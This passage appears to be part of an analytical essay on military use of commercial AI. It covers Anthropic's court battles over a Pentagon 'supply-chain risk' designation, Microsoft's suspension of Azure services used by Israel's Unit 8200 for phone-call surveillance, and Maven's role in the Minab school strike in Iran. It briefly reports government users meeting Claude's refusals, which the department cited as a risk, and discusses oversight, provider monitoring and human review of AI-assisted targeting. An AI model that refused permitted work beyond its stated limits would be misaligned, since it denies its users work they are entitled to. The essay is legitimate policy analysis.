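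The government's one decent argument against milder measures was that ending its contract with Anthropic would not have been enough, because Claude could still reach the military as part of another company's product. Much of the military's use of Claude had come through such partners. Lin replied that Michael had not mentioned this in his memorandum and that ordinary purchasing rules already restrict subcontracts with barred companies. But the rule she cited exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, which may well include the general model of Claude, so this part of her reasoning is weaker than the rest.

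Anthropic did not win on every claim. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because Anthropic had barely argued it. She also ruled against it on one claim concerning Health and Human Services, Veterans Affairs, Commerce, NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission, because those agencies had taken only interim steps.

### The ruling in Washington

The second designation, under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, had stayed in force. That 2018 law sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Lin could not block the designation. On 8 April the appeals court declined to suspend it while it heard the case, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the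 military obtains AI during a war. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic therefore remained designated a supply-chain risk under one law but not the other for the next five months.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the department. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk in Claude. They cited the refusals some government users had encountered and the dispute over the overseas operation, which had left the department unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended".

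The majority also rejected the free-speech claim. It reasoned that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting stricter regulation of AI. This was a narrower description of Anthropic's speech than Lin's, which had focused mainly on the company's public criticism of the department during the negotiation. Bot Mutiny reports that the department's reasons in this case came largely from an under secretary's memorandum, evidently Michael's, that includes complaints about that criticism.

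Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to one published summary of the D.C. Circuit case, she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. That argument would have supported the majority's position, so the summary most likely omits a "not". Law & Crime reported that she called Hegseth's action a "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. She clearly objected to the action, but the remark doesn't establish the legal ground for her dissent.

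### Why the courts disagreed

The two courts were applying different laws to different actions.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate a product |
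| Actions under review | Trump's order, the contractor ban and the designation | The department's exclusion of Claude |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the department, 2–1 |

"Any person" covers a domestic company with no hostile intent, and "manipulate" is milder than "subvert". A company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks has arguably manipulated the product's design to deny the buyer some of its functions. But this reading is too broad, because every provider trains its models to refuse some things, and every software company decides what its product won't do. Congress also put "manipulate" at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, which suggests it meant something more sinister. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own statements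 point to a different kind of threat.

The judges also used Anthropic's evidence for opposite purposes. In California, the court relied on the company's sworn statements to reject the fear of a remote shutdown. In Washington, the majority, Katsas and Rao, cited Anthropic executives' account of training Claude on principles and values. The executives had described this as a safety measure, but the two judges took it as proof that the company's preferences come with the product.

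The majority and Lin also interpreted the overseas operation differently. The majority described a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use, whereas Lin saw only a question whose purpose nobody had explained. Her description is closer to the evidence she had. But the majority did not need to show that Anthropic had interfered, because it treated the department's uncertainty as part of the risk.

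The underlying disagreement is about trust. Lin thought distrust had to rest on some fact that suggested sabotage, and that a supplier's stubbornness did not suggest it. Otherwise a secretary could apply the label to any company he found too arrogant. Katsas and Rao seemed to think the technology itself made trust essential. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government. If nobody can fully inspect a model, the buyer has to rely on the people who made it, and judges are poorly placed to decide whom the military should rely on.

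That is a serious argument, but it applies equally to every supplier of such models, including those that signed an any-lawful-use clause. Anthropic differed in saying openly what it would not allow. If suppliers are considered less trustworthy for stating their limits, others will learn not to disclose their reservations.

The government's positions in the two cases are also hard to reconcile. In Washington it won on the basis that it had excluded Anthropic for refusing the clause, but in California it had argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If that is true, accepting the clause would not have removed the risk, so the refusal can't fully explain the exclusion.

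The courts also disagreed about fair procedure. Lin held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply before the penalties took effect. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which required the department to give Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, that chance before listing it as a Chinese military company. Section 4713 also normally requires advance notice, but allows a delay for urgent national security reasons. The majority was satisfied that the department had notified Anthropic promptly and heard its objections later. Anthropic says it received the 3 March determination on 19 March. The urgency is open to doubt, since the department gave itself 180 days to remove the software.

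Both rulings let the department stop buying Claude, and neither requires it to accept a supplier's limits. Lin's ruling protects civilian agencies and unrelated business from the effects of the dispute, while the D.C. Circuit's ruling covers only the department's own supply chain. Together they roughly restore the separation between military and civilian customers that Trump and Hegseth had removed in one afternoon.

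In practice, civilian and military use remain hard to separate. CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Lawyers at Blank Rome, who have less at stake in the outcome, suggest in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A company with one military contract and many civilian ones may find that simpler than keeping two sets of tools.

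### The appeals and the replacement of Claude

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the panel was divided and read a rarely used law in a new way, which makes a rehearing more likely than usual. The government's separate appeal against Lin's preliminary injunction was on hold in August, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

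Other parts of the government wanted Anthropic's newest technology. In April the company announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, and gave government partners access to it. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together. According to press reports cited in Lin's order, NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) started using the model at around the same time. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which was then telling the D.C. Circuit that Anthropic's products endangered its systems. The NSA may have judged that finding flaws in its software before an enemy did was worth the risk, but its choice is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

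The military has nevertheless replaced Claude in most of its classified work. The 180-day deadline for removing it fell at the start of September. By the end of that month, about 90 per cent of the work had moved to other companies, and the department expected to move the rest by October. The change took roughly the six months that Hegseth had allowed. The military had called Claude an unacceptable risk but kept using it in wartime during those months.

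A victory for Anthropic at the full court would remove the label and make it easier for contractors to use Claude, but the department could still refuse to buy from any company that won't sign the clause. Lin made this point in March, when her injunction left the department free to move to other suppliers. Anthropic can keep its two limits in its own contracts, but it can't impose them on the models that replaced Claude. Only Congress could write them into law for every supplier.

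## Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200: what a cloud provider can see and stop

Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon does with Claude on classified networks or switch the model off there. Microsoft had much more control over the Israeli military's use of Azure, its commercial cloud, which rents out storage, computing power and AI over the internet. Microsoft owned the machines, recorded how much each customer used, and could disable an account remotely. In September 2025 it disabled some services used by part of Israel's Ministry of Defense. The press identified the user as Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, which had reportedly stored recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Azure. The unit's commander had discussed the project with Microsoft almost four years before Microsoft acted.

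### What the Israeli military bought

Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people and taking more than 250 hostages. The war that followed strained the Israeli military's own servers, and the military relied increasingly on outside companies. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press (AP) investigation, used internal company data to show that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI artificial intelligence in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level before the attack. By July 2024, the data the military kept on Microsoft's servers had doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes (13,600 terabytes).

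The 200-fold increase is hard to interpret because AP gave no absolute amount for the period before the war, and a small starting amount can produce a large multiple. The figure also combines many kinds of work, such as translating a captured letter and searching phone transcripts for a suspect.

An Israeli intelligence officer told AP about the second kind of work, in which the military used Azure to transcribe and translate calls, texts and audio messages gathered through mass surveillance. The officer could then search the text, for example for people giving each other directions, and compare the results with the military's own targeting systems. In this account, Azure produced material that helped officers choose targets but did not choose them itself. Translation added another possible source of error, and one intelligence officer had seen targeting mistakes that relied on bad machine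 translations from Arabic to Hebrew.

The military told AP that its analysts independently examine targets with senior officers, and that an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations. It said AI produced more targets faster, "but not at the expense of accuracy", and had often helped reduce civilian casualties. The usage data cannot confirm or refute these claims because it records only how much AI the military used.

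### How the account grew

Microsoft (2025) described its dealings with the ministry as "a standard commercial relationship". Azure customers usually buy services through subscriptions, each with its own bill, and pay for what they use. A customer that needs another 100 terabytes of storage can use it and pay more the next month. Microsoft doesn't have to design anything new or ask what the space is for.

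Israeli military units could also sign contracts independently from their own budgets, according to *The Israeli military is one of Microsoft’s top AI customers*, a January 2025 report on leaked documents reposted by Palestina Komitee. Abraham, writing for the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine, found that dozens of units had bought Azure services. According to the research centre Who Profits, the buyers of AI services included Unit 8200, the military attorney's office and Ofek, the air force unit responsible for the military's target bank. They bought translation, speech-to-text, document analysis and OpenAI's language model.

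A hospital could buy the same four services, and the military could assemble a surveillance system from these ordinary parts, so Microsoft had no single military product to approve or reject. Microsoft said it had never created or provided surveillance software for the ministry, and that armies typically use their own or buy it from defence suppliers. That may be true, but the employees who complained were worried about how the military used Microsoft's products, whatever Microsoft had designed them for.

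Microsoft's terms required human oversight and banned using its services "in any manner that inflicts harm on individuals or organizations". Taken literally, that ban would stop a unit that maintains a bank of bombing targets from using Azure for its main job. Microsoft evidently read the ban less literally, because it was openly selling AI services to an army at war and said in May 2025 that it had found no breach.

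### OpenAI's models through a reseller

OpenAI told AP that it had no partnership with the Israeli military, but the military was using OpenAI's models, which it bought from Microsoft through Azure.

A contract normally binds only the parties to it. OpenAI supplied its models to Microsoft under one contract and Microsoft sold access to the ministry under another, so the ministry had not necessarily promised OpenAI anything. The model maker's usage policy binds the final customer only if the reseller has to include that policy or an equivalent in its own terms. The reseller usually also has to enforce it, since it holds the account records and can suspend the service, but it earns money from the customer it would be suspending. The model maker may not know who that customer is.

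Microsoft says its Acceptable Use Policy and AI Code of Conduct bound the ministry. These overlap with OpenAI's ban on using its products to harm people, but Microsoft decides how to interpret them. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024, two months before the peak AP measured. The timing doesn't prove that the change caused the increase, and Microsoft would have had to apply the old ban too.

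### The phone calls

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on internal Microsoft documents leaked to the Guardian.

In late 2021 Yossi Sariel, then head of Unit 8200, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won support for a customised, segregated area within Azure. Until then, the unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects, but with Azure it began to store the calls of millions. Israeli sources said the goal was to store "a million calls an hour".

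The leaked documents suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. +972 Magazine cautions that nobody can tell how much of this belonged to Unit 8200. The number of hours is only an illustration. It assumes about 58 megabytes per hour, roughly the quality of an ordinary music file, but compressed phone calls take up much less space and video takes up much more. Firstpost repeats a lower press figure of up to 8,000 terabytes for the surveillance programme itself.

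Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. The recordings also often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. An officer who had served there said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it looked in the archive for an excuse. Several sources insisted that the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. Both accounts are plausible, since an archive of everyone's calls will include a few attackers' plans along with embarrassing remarks by many other people.

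Microsoft disputes the investigation's account of how much the company knew. According to the leaked documents, engineers from Microsoft and Unit 8200 were in daily contact, and the unit told the company that it intended to move up to 70 per cent of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret files. One intelligence source said that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could easily guess what the storage was for, because the unit had told them it had run out of space for audio files. Microsoft replied that the work concerned cybersecurity, that it offers similar protections to banks and retailers, and that it had never been aware of any surveillance of civilians. It added that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the meeting.

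The documents on the 2021 meeting did not mention Palestinians, which fits Microsoft's claim that its leaders did not know. But an intelligence agency that wants to store an enormous amount of audio has probably been recording people, so Microsoft had enough information to ask who was being recorded.

The Israeli military first said that it works with civilian companies under "legally supervised agreements" and in accordance with international law. After publication, it denied that Microsoft had ever worked with it on "the storage or processing of data". This denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement three months earlier, which listed cloud services and AI translation among what it sold the ministry. The military may have meant only that Microsoft's staff did not handle the data themselves.

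### How Microsoft reached a finding without reading the data

Microsoft had already carried out one review by then. In May 2025 it announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It had interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents with the help of an outside firm, but it admitted in the same statement that there was much it could not see.

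| Information | Could Microsoft see it? |
|---|---|
| Bills, storage volumes, data-centre locations and types of service | Yes, in its own business records |
| Recordings, transcripts and other files on Azure | Microsoft says it does not read customers' content in this type of investigation |
| Use of Microsoft software on the ministry's own computers | No |
| Israeli government work on other companies' clouds | No |

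On an air-gapped system, the provider would see nothing in the table except what the customer chose to report. On Azure, Microsoft was unaware of the recordings partly because its policy was not to open customers' files. The policy is reasonable because few hospitals, banks or foreign governments would use a cloud whose owner opened their files whenever a newspaper made an allegation.

The first review also depended on what employees were willing to say. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, an analysis by the Institute for Human Rights and Business, concludes that the review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least."

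On 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. Six weeks later the company's president told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including information about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He said investigators had examined financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but none of the ministry's content.

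A cloud provider can learn a lot from business records without opening a customer's data. Suppose an army's bills show that each month it adds 60 terabytes of storage, sends a million hours of audio to a transcription service, and orders a large volume of Arabic translation. That is far too much audio to be office dictation. The bills don't show whose voices are in the recordings or whether a court approved the interception, but the volume makes it unlikely that the army is listening only to a short list of suspects. Emails between engineers and the customer could fill in some of the gaps.

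Microsoft suspended the services before it had complete proof and, according to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* from June 2026, gave the ministry an opportunity to show that its use had complied with the terms. This is sensible when a provider has promised not to read a customer's files, because the customer can easily produce evidence that the provider can't collect. But Microsoft never said publicly which elements of the reporting it had confirmed, and Smith did not name Unit 8200. The Guardian identified the unit and stated that it had broken the terms of service, as The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data* makes clear.

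Microsoft had the means to detect the problem during the first review, since most of the relevant records must have existed by then, but it needed a leak to know what to look for. By August, journalists had told it which customer, which country and what kind of data to check. Smith thanked the Guardian for this and acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft "could not access" because of its privacy commitments.

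### What stopped and what went on

Microsoft disabled certain subscriptions, including some storage and AI services. It continued to sell the ministry software, professional services, Azure storage, and AI services such as translation. It also continued to help protect Israel from cyberattacks. The military still had hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and according to an AP story carried by MarketBeat, Microsoft would not say how it would prevent the military from moving the surveillance work to one of them.

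The military may not have needed the services Microsoft blocked. The Daily Star's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military’s use of spy tech* reports that the recordings had moved from the Dutch data centres to other providers in the weeks before the announcement. Microsoft says only that, according to press reports, the ministry "apparently planned" to move them to a competitor. An Israeli security official told AP that the decision would do "no damage". Officials have an obvious reason to play down the effect, but moving the archive would have allowed the surveillance to continue with another supplier. Microsoft could stop supporting the surveillance but couldn't make the customer delete the recordings.

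Google and Amazon sell cloud and AI services to Israel, including its military, under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021. In October 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that the contract bars both companies from suspending Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their terms of service. Microsoft had no such agreement, which left it more exposed to legal and ethical pressure, according to a daily.dev summary of reporting by the Israeli business newspaper Globes.

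If the recordings went to Google or Amazon, the company holding them may therefore have given up the power Microsoft used. Critics also have less information about those two companies. EFF, an American digital rights group, asked both how they were keeping their human-rights promises, and neither gave a substantive answer.

### Staff, critics and the changes of 2026

Microsoft acted under pressure from its employees as well as the press. No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former workers, had disrupted company events, including a speech by Nadella in May 2025. Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military* reports that Microsoft fired five employees over the protests. In July 2025, 60 investors holding $80 million of Microsoft's shares asked it to review how it monitors customers who misuse AI. Their stake was tiny for a company of Microsoft's size, so they had little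 leverage beyond publicity.

Many critics thought the September decision was too narrow. Amnesty International welcomed it but wanted Microsoft to review all its contracts with Israel, and Human Rights Watch (2025) joined other groups in calling for a wider suspension. They argue that other units could use the same services in similar ways. Microsoft says it acts on evidence about particular uses, but it has accepted that it will not look at the best evidence. KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reports that in August 2026 organisers of the previous year's protest camp at Microsoft's headquarters were still demanding that the company cut its ties to the Israeli military.

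Within Microsoft, the consequences fell mainly on its Israeli subsidiary. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that the subsidiary's general manager, Alon Haimovich, left in May 2026 after an internal investigation into its work with the ministry. Several governance managers also left, and Microsoft France temporarily took over the office. Daily Sabah's *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over military surveillance ties* reports that the investigation examined whether Israeli staff had told headquarters everything about the military's use of Azure. Microsoft's announcement praised Haimovich's record and did not present his departure as a punishment. No Azure for Apartheid told The National (2026) that the company was trying to sweep its actions under the rug.

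In the final summary in June 2026, Microsoft promised stricter checks before national-security contracts, periodic reviews as a customer's work changes, better staff training and a way to raise concerns anonymously. Periodic reviews could help most, since the military's use grew long after it had become a customer. Microsoft will also re-examine how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States. Secrecy rules could stop the staff who best understand an account from warning headquarters about it, as with OpenAI's cleared engineers. The Decoder notes that the summary omits the staff departures and that nobody examined the contents of the data.

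The business relationship has shrunk but not ended. In May, JNS, a Jewish news agency, reported that the ministry was expected to renew important Microsoft contracts later in the year, probably on a smaller scale. By then, military units had moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google.

European law may now help outsiders see what remains of Microsoft's work for Israel. Israel's Justice Ministry warned in 2022 that storing intelligence abroad could expose cloud companies to lawsuits over human rights, and Microsoft was alarmed that the servers were in Europe, according to the IHRB analysis. On 7 December 2026 the Dutch group The Rights Forum and the campaign group Eko asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft over Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits for work, medical care, prayer or family visits. Anadolu's *Rights groups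 accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* reports that the complaint relies on a whistleblower's internal records, which Amnesty's Security Lab reviewed. The groups say the records show that Microsoft's servers in the Dutch town of Middenmeer run the app's monitoring, security and login functions.

On the same day, a coalition of legal groups sent Microsoft a second warning that its contracts were probably contributing to violations of international law, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft's Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026). The Dutch complaint could have more effect if the authority takes it up, because a regulator can demand technical records that journalists have so far obtained only through leaks. The authority would also have to deal with Al Munasseq, which is difficult to classify as civilian or military because patients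 use it to reach hospitals and the army uses it to decide whether they may go.

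## Maven in the Iran war: who answers for a strike

Israeli intelligence officers searched phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, then compared the results with their own targeting systems. The US military does both kinds of work in one program, Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven's users had access to Claude when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. On the morning of 28 February, missiles hit a girls' primary school in the southern town of Minab. At least 157 people died, most of them children, according to Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian deaths.

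### From a picture to a strike

Palantir has been the main contractor on the Pentagon's Maven programme since shortly after Google left it in 2018. The Maven Smart System is the part that officers and analysts see. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, draws on Pentagon demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The system puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. By 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding 179 data sources into it.

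Suppose a drone films a lorry park. A computer-vision model labels an object in the footage as a missile launcher and draws a yellow box around it. An officer checks the label and selects the target. Maven then ranks the aircraft and missiles that could attack it, based on distance, fuel and time to strike. The officer chooses one, orders the attack and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that people used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

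In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in an Army corps using Maven matched the performance of the more than 2,000 people who did the targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison mostly measures how fast a team can process targets and doesn't show how often the targets were the right ones.

### What the language model does

Maven connects to language models through a layer of Palantir's software called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. The documents that CSIS reviewed list several tools built on it, including one that lets users ask questions about files they have uploaded and another that provides assistants that draw on an organisation's own information. A 2023 Palantir demonstration showed an assistant proposing courses of action on a battlefield, but this illustrated planned features.

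The public has to rely on the press to learn what Claude did in Iran. The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Claude quickly scans and summarises relevant documents. Klare (2026) goes further in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writing that commanders can use Maven and Claude together to list targets by type, rank them by importance and produce new lists after each attack.

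The accounts may be compatible, because Klare does not separate Claude's share of this from the rest of Maven's, and sorting 500 approved radar sites by importance is a different job from finding a new one. Claude may not have been the only language model involved. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the government, in a court case about one of Elon Musk's data centres, said it had used his company's AI to enable strikes on Iran. By October the Pentagon had replaced Anthropic's technology, according to Palantir's chief technology officer (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

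In the published accounts, a person approves each strike. How much that person can check depends on the time available. A team of 20 working 12-hour days for three days before the war would have 720 hours, or about 43 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. That is long enough to look at a recent satellite picture, but probably not to trace the source of every entry in a file. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, warned that approval could become "a mere formality" because people tend to trust a machine's output.

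### The school in Minab

The school building was once part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, says that between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians fenced the building off, took down watchtowers, opened three public entrances, and painted the walls blue and pink. The school also had a website. But the Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the U.S. military's target data, still listed the building as part of the base, and Central Command reportedly used that entry to prepare the strike without checking it against current images.

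The missiles hit between about 10:00 and 10:45, during lessons. Just Security counts three. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and phoned their parents to collect them, and the second missile hit that room. Bloomberg's later investigation counted two. Both identify the weapon as the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that no country in the war except the United States is known to operate.

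In March, officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had compiled target lists over many years. Albergotti added that AI would probably not make this error, since an internet search could have found the school.

Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review gave Bloomberg a different account in September. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports that they described a series of preventable failures, including overreliance on Maven. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, gives more of Bloomberg's detail. An analyst had noticed the changes to the building in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. Hegseth's cuts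 had reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. Some of the command's staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, but it did not.

The March and September accounts are more consistent than the headlines suggest. Nobody has produced evidence that an AI model picked out the school. People made the original mistake years earlier, and others then seem to have relied on software to catch it, which the software may not have been designed to do. Albergotti is probably right that a simple automated search would have helped. The US military had one of the most advanced targeting systems in the world, but evidently either did not run that search or did not act on the result.

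### What the parties say

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Erfan treats this as a fix for the gap that investigators had described. The feature shows that such a check was technically possible, but not that Palantir had a duty to provide it earlier. American courts generally refuse to treat a later repair as proof of fault, partly so that companies are not afraid to make repairs.

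According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. His claim not to know is believable because Anthropic cannot read prompts on classified networks.

The government has said the least, and its statements are hard to reconcile. President Trump first blamed Iran, and said on 24 June, "I don't think it was us." But an American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. According to Airwars, the US acknowledged that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the neighbouring base. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the inquiry was complex because the school was "located on an active Iranian cruise missile base". The satellite pictures contradict him,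 unless he only meant that the school was next to the base.

We still don't know whether an officer used any language model on the Minab file, whether Maven displayed the age of the target entry, or whether anyone saw the result of the first missile before the next one hit. The department could probably answer these questions from its records, since Claude Gov's monitor logs risk scores for prompts.

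### The state and its commanders

Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and the United States accepted this rule in the Hague Convention of 1907. If the strike was unlawful, the United States owes reparation, even if Palantir's software or an Anthropic model contributed to the mistake. It can try to recover the money from a supplier, but it can't make the families seek reparation from the supplier instead.

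Whether the strike was unlawful depends largely on how careful the planners were. The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The United States accepts an honest and reasonable mistake as a defence. Just Security argues that reasonableness would be difficult to show for a fixed building whose conversion to a school was visible in public satellite images. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) also concluded that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. I find this convincing because the building had been a school for about ten years, which made its use easier to verify than the contents of a moving car.

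The obligation is hard to enforce because the International Court of Justice can hear a case against the United States only with some form of American consent. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Iran sued under an aviation treaty, and the United States settled in 1996, paying $61.8 million to victims' families without admitting fault. No similar treaty clearly gives the court jurisdiction over a strike on a school.

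A commander's personal liability is harder to establish than the state's. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, attacking a civilian building is a war crime only if it is intentional. Someone who believed the school was a naval building lacked that intent. Erfan mentions a UN finding that the attack probably meets the legal definition of a war crime, but Just Security's more cautious view seems better on the facts reported so far.

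Command responsibility makes a superior answerable for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. Under the statute, a military commander can be liable if he knew of the crime or should have known of it in the circumstances. Just Security writes that the commander must have known of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it, but the statute applies that test to civilian superiors. Under either test, a subordinate must have committed a crime, and an honest mistake about the building is not a crime.

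American military law offers a more practical route. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice punishes dereliction of duty, and a prosecutor would only need to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it. But that person is hard to identify. The analyst who noticed the school in 2019 did part of the job. The officers who prepared the strike used the official database, and the lawyers reviewed a file that described a naval building. A court-martial cannot try the budget decision that shrank the civilian-harm team. Everyone involved can blame somebody else, and adding software to the process lets them blame the software too.

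### Is Claude part of a weapon?

Since 1974, Pentagon policy has also required legal reviews of new weapons before the military uses them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to check whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances, but the United States never ratified the protocol.

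A Tomahawk missile needs a weapons review, but a general model such as Claude has no particular military purpose. Nobody thinks the Army must review its word processor because officers type orders on it. Anthropic could fairly say that summarising a document injures no one. If every tool that informs an attack counted as a weapon, weather forecasts would count too.

But article 36 also covers "means" and "methods", and these words make little sense if they apply only to explosives. When Maven proposes targets and ranks the weapons to use on them, it shapes whom the military attacks and how. I think the need for a weapons review should depend on what the model does in the system. A model needs no such review when it helps a clerk on GenAI.mil write a leave request. But if an officer approves a strike after reading the same model's summary of a target file, the review should cover Maven and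 the model together, including how the summary presents old or conflicting evidence.

Reviewing the combination is hard in practice because a newer model may summarise the same file differently. A missile's design can stay fixed for years, but under the Pentagon's 30-day rule the models would change often. Lawyers would need to test each new version on a standard set of target files, some with deliberate errors. An ordinary review might still have missed the Minab problem, because reviewers mainly check whether lawful use is possible, and Maven can clearly be used lawfully when its data is up to date.

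Warren's July letter cited the January 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's own rule on autonomy. The directive requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a human to approve every shot. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action.

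The Minab strike does not fit that definition, because people chose the coordinates and ordered the launch. It may have formally met the directive's standard. But people can only correct an error if they have the time and information to notice it, and the word "appropriate" leaves the department to decide how much of each is enough. Warren asked how the department decides this and whether it intends to change the directive.

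### The government-contractor defence

Companies that supply the military have a special protection in American courts. In 1983 David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, drowned after his aircraft crashed into the sea off Virginia during training. Service members and their families generally cannot sue the government over deaths in service, so Boyle's father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure.

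In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a contractor who meets three conditions is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment. The Court reasoned that the choice of design belongs to the government, and that lawsuits against contractors would let juries second-guess that choice and would raise the price of equipment. The three conditions don't apply well to a model like Claude.

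| Condition | A helicopter built to order | A commercial language model |
|---|---|---|
| The government approved reasonably precise specifications | Officials can approve drawings of the hatch | The provider designs and trains the model, and officials test the finished product |
| The equipment conformed to them | An inspector can measure the hatch | Without a specification for how the model treats conflicting evidence, there is little to measure |
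| The supplier warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not | The maker may know from tests that the hatch jams | The provider can warn of false answers in general, but may never learn how the military uses the model |

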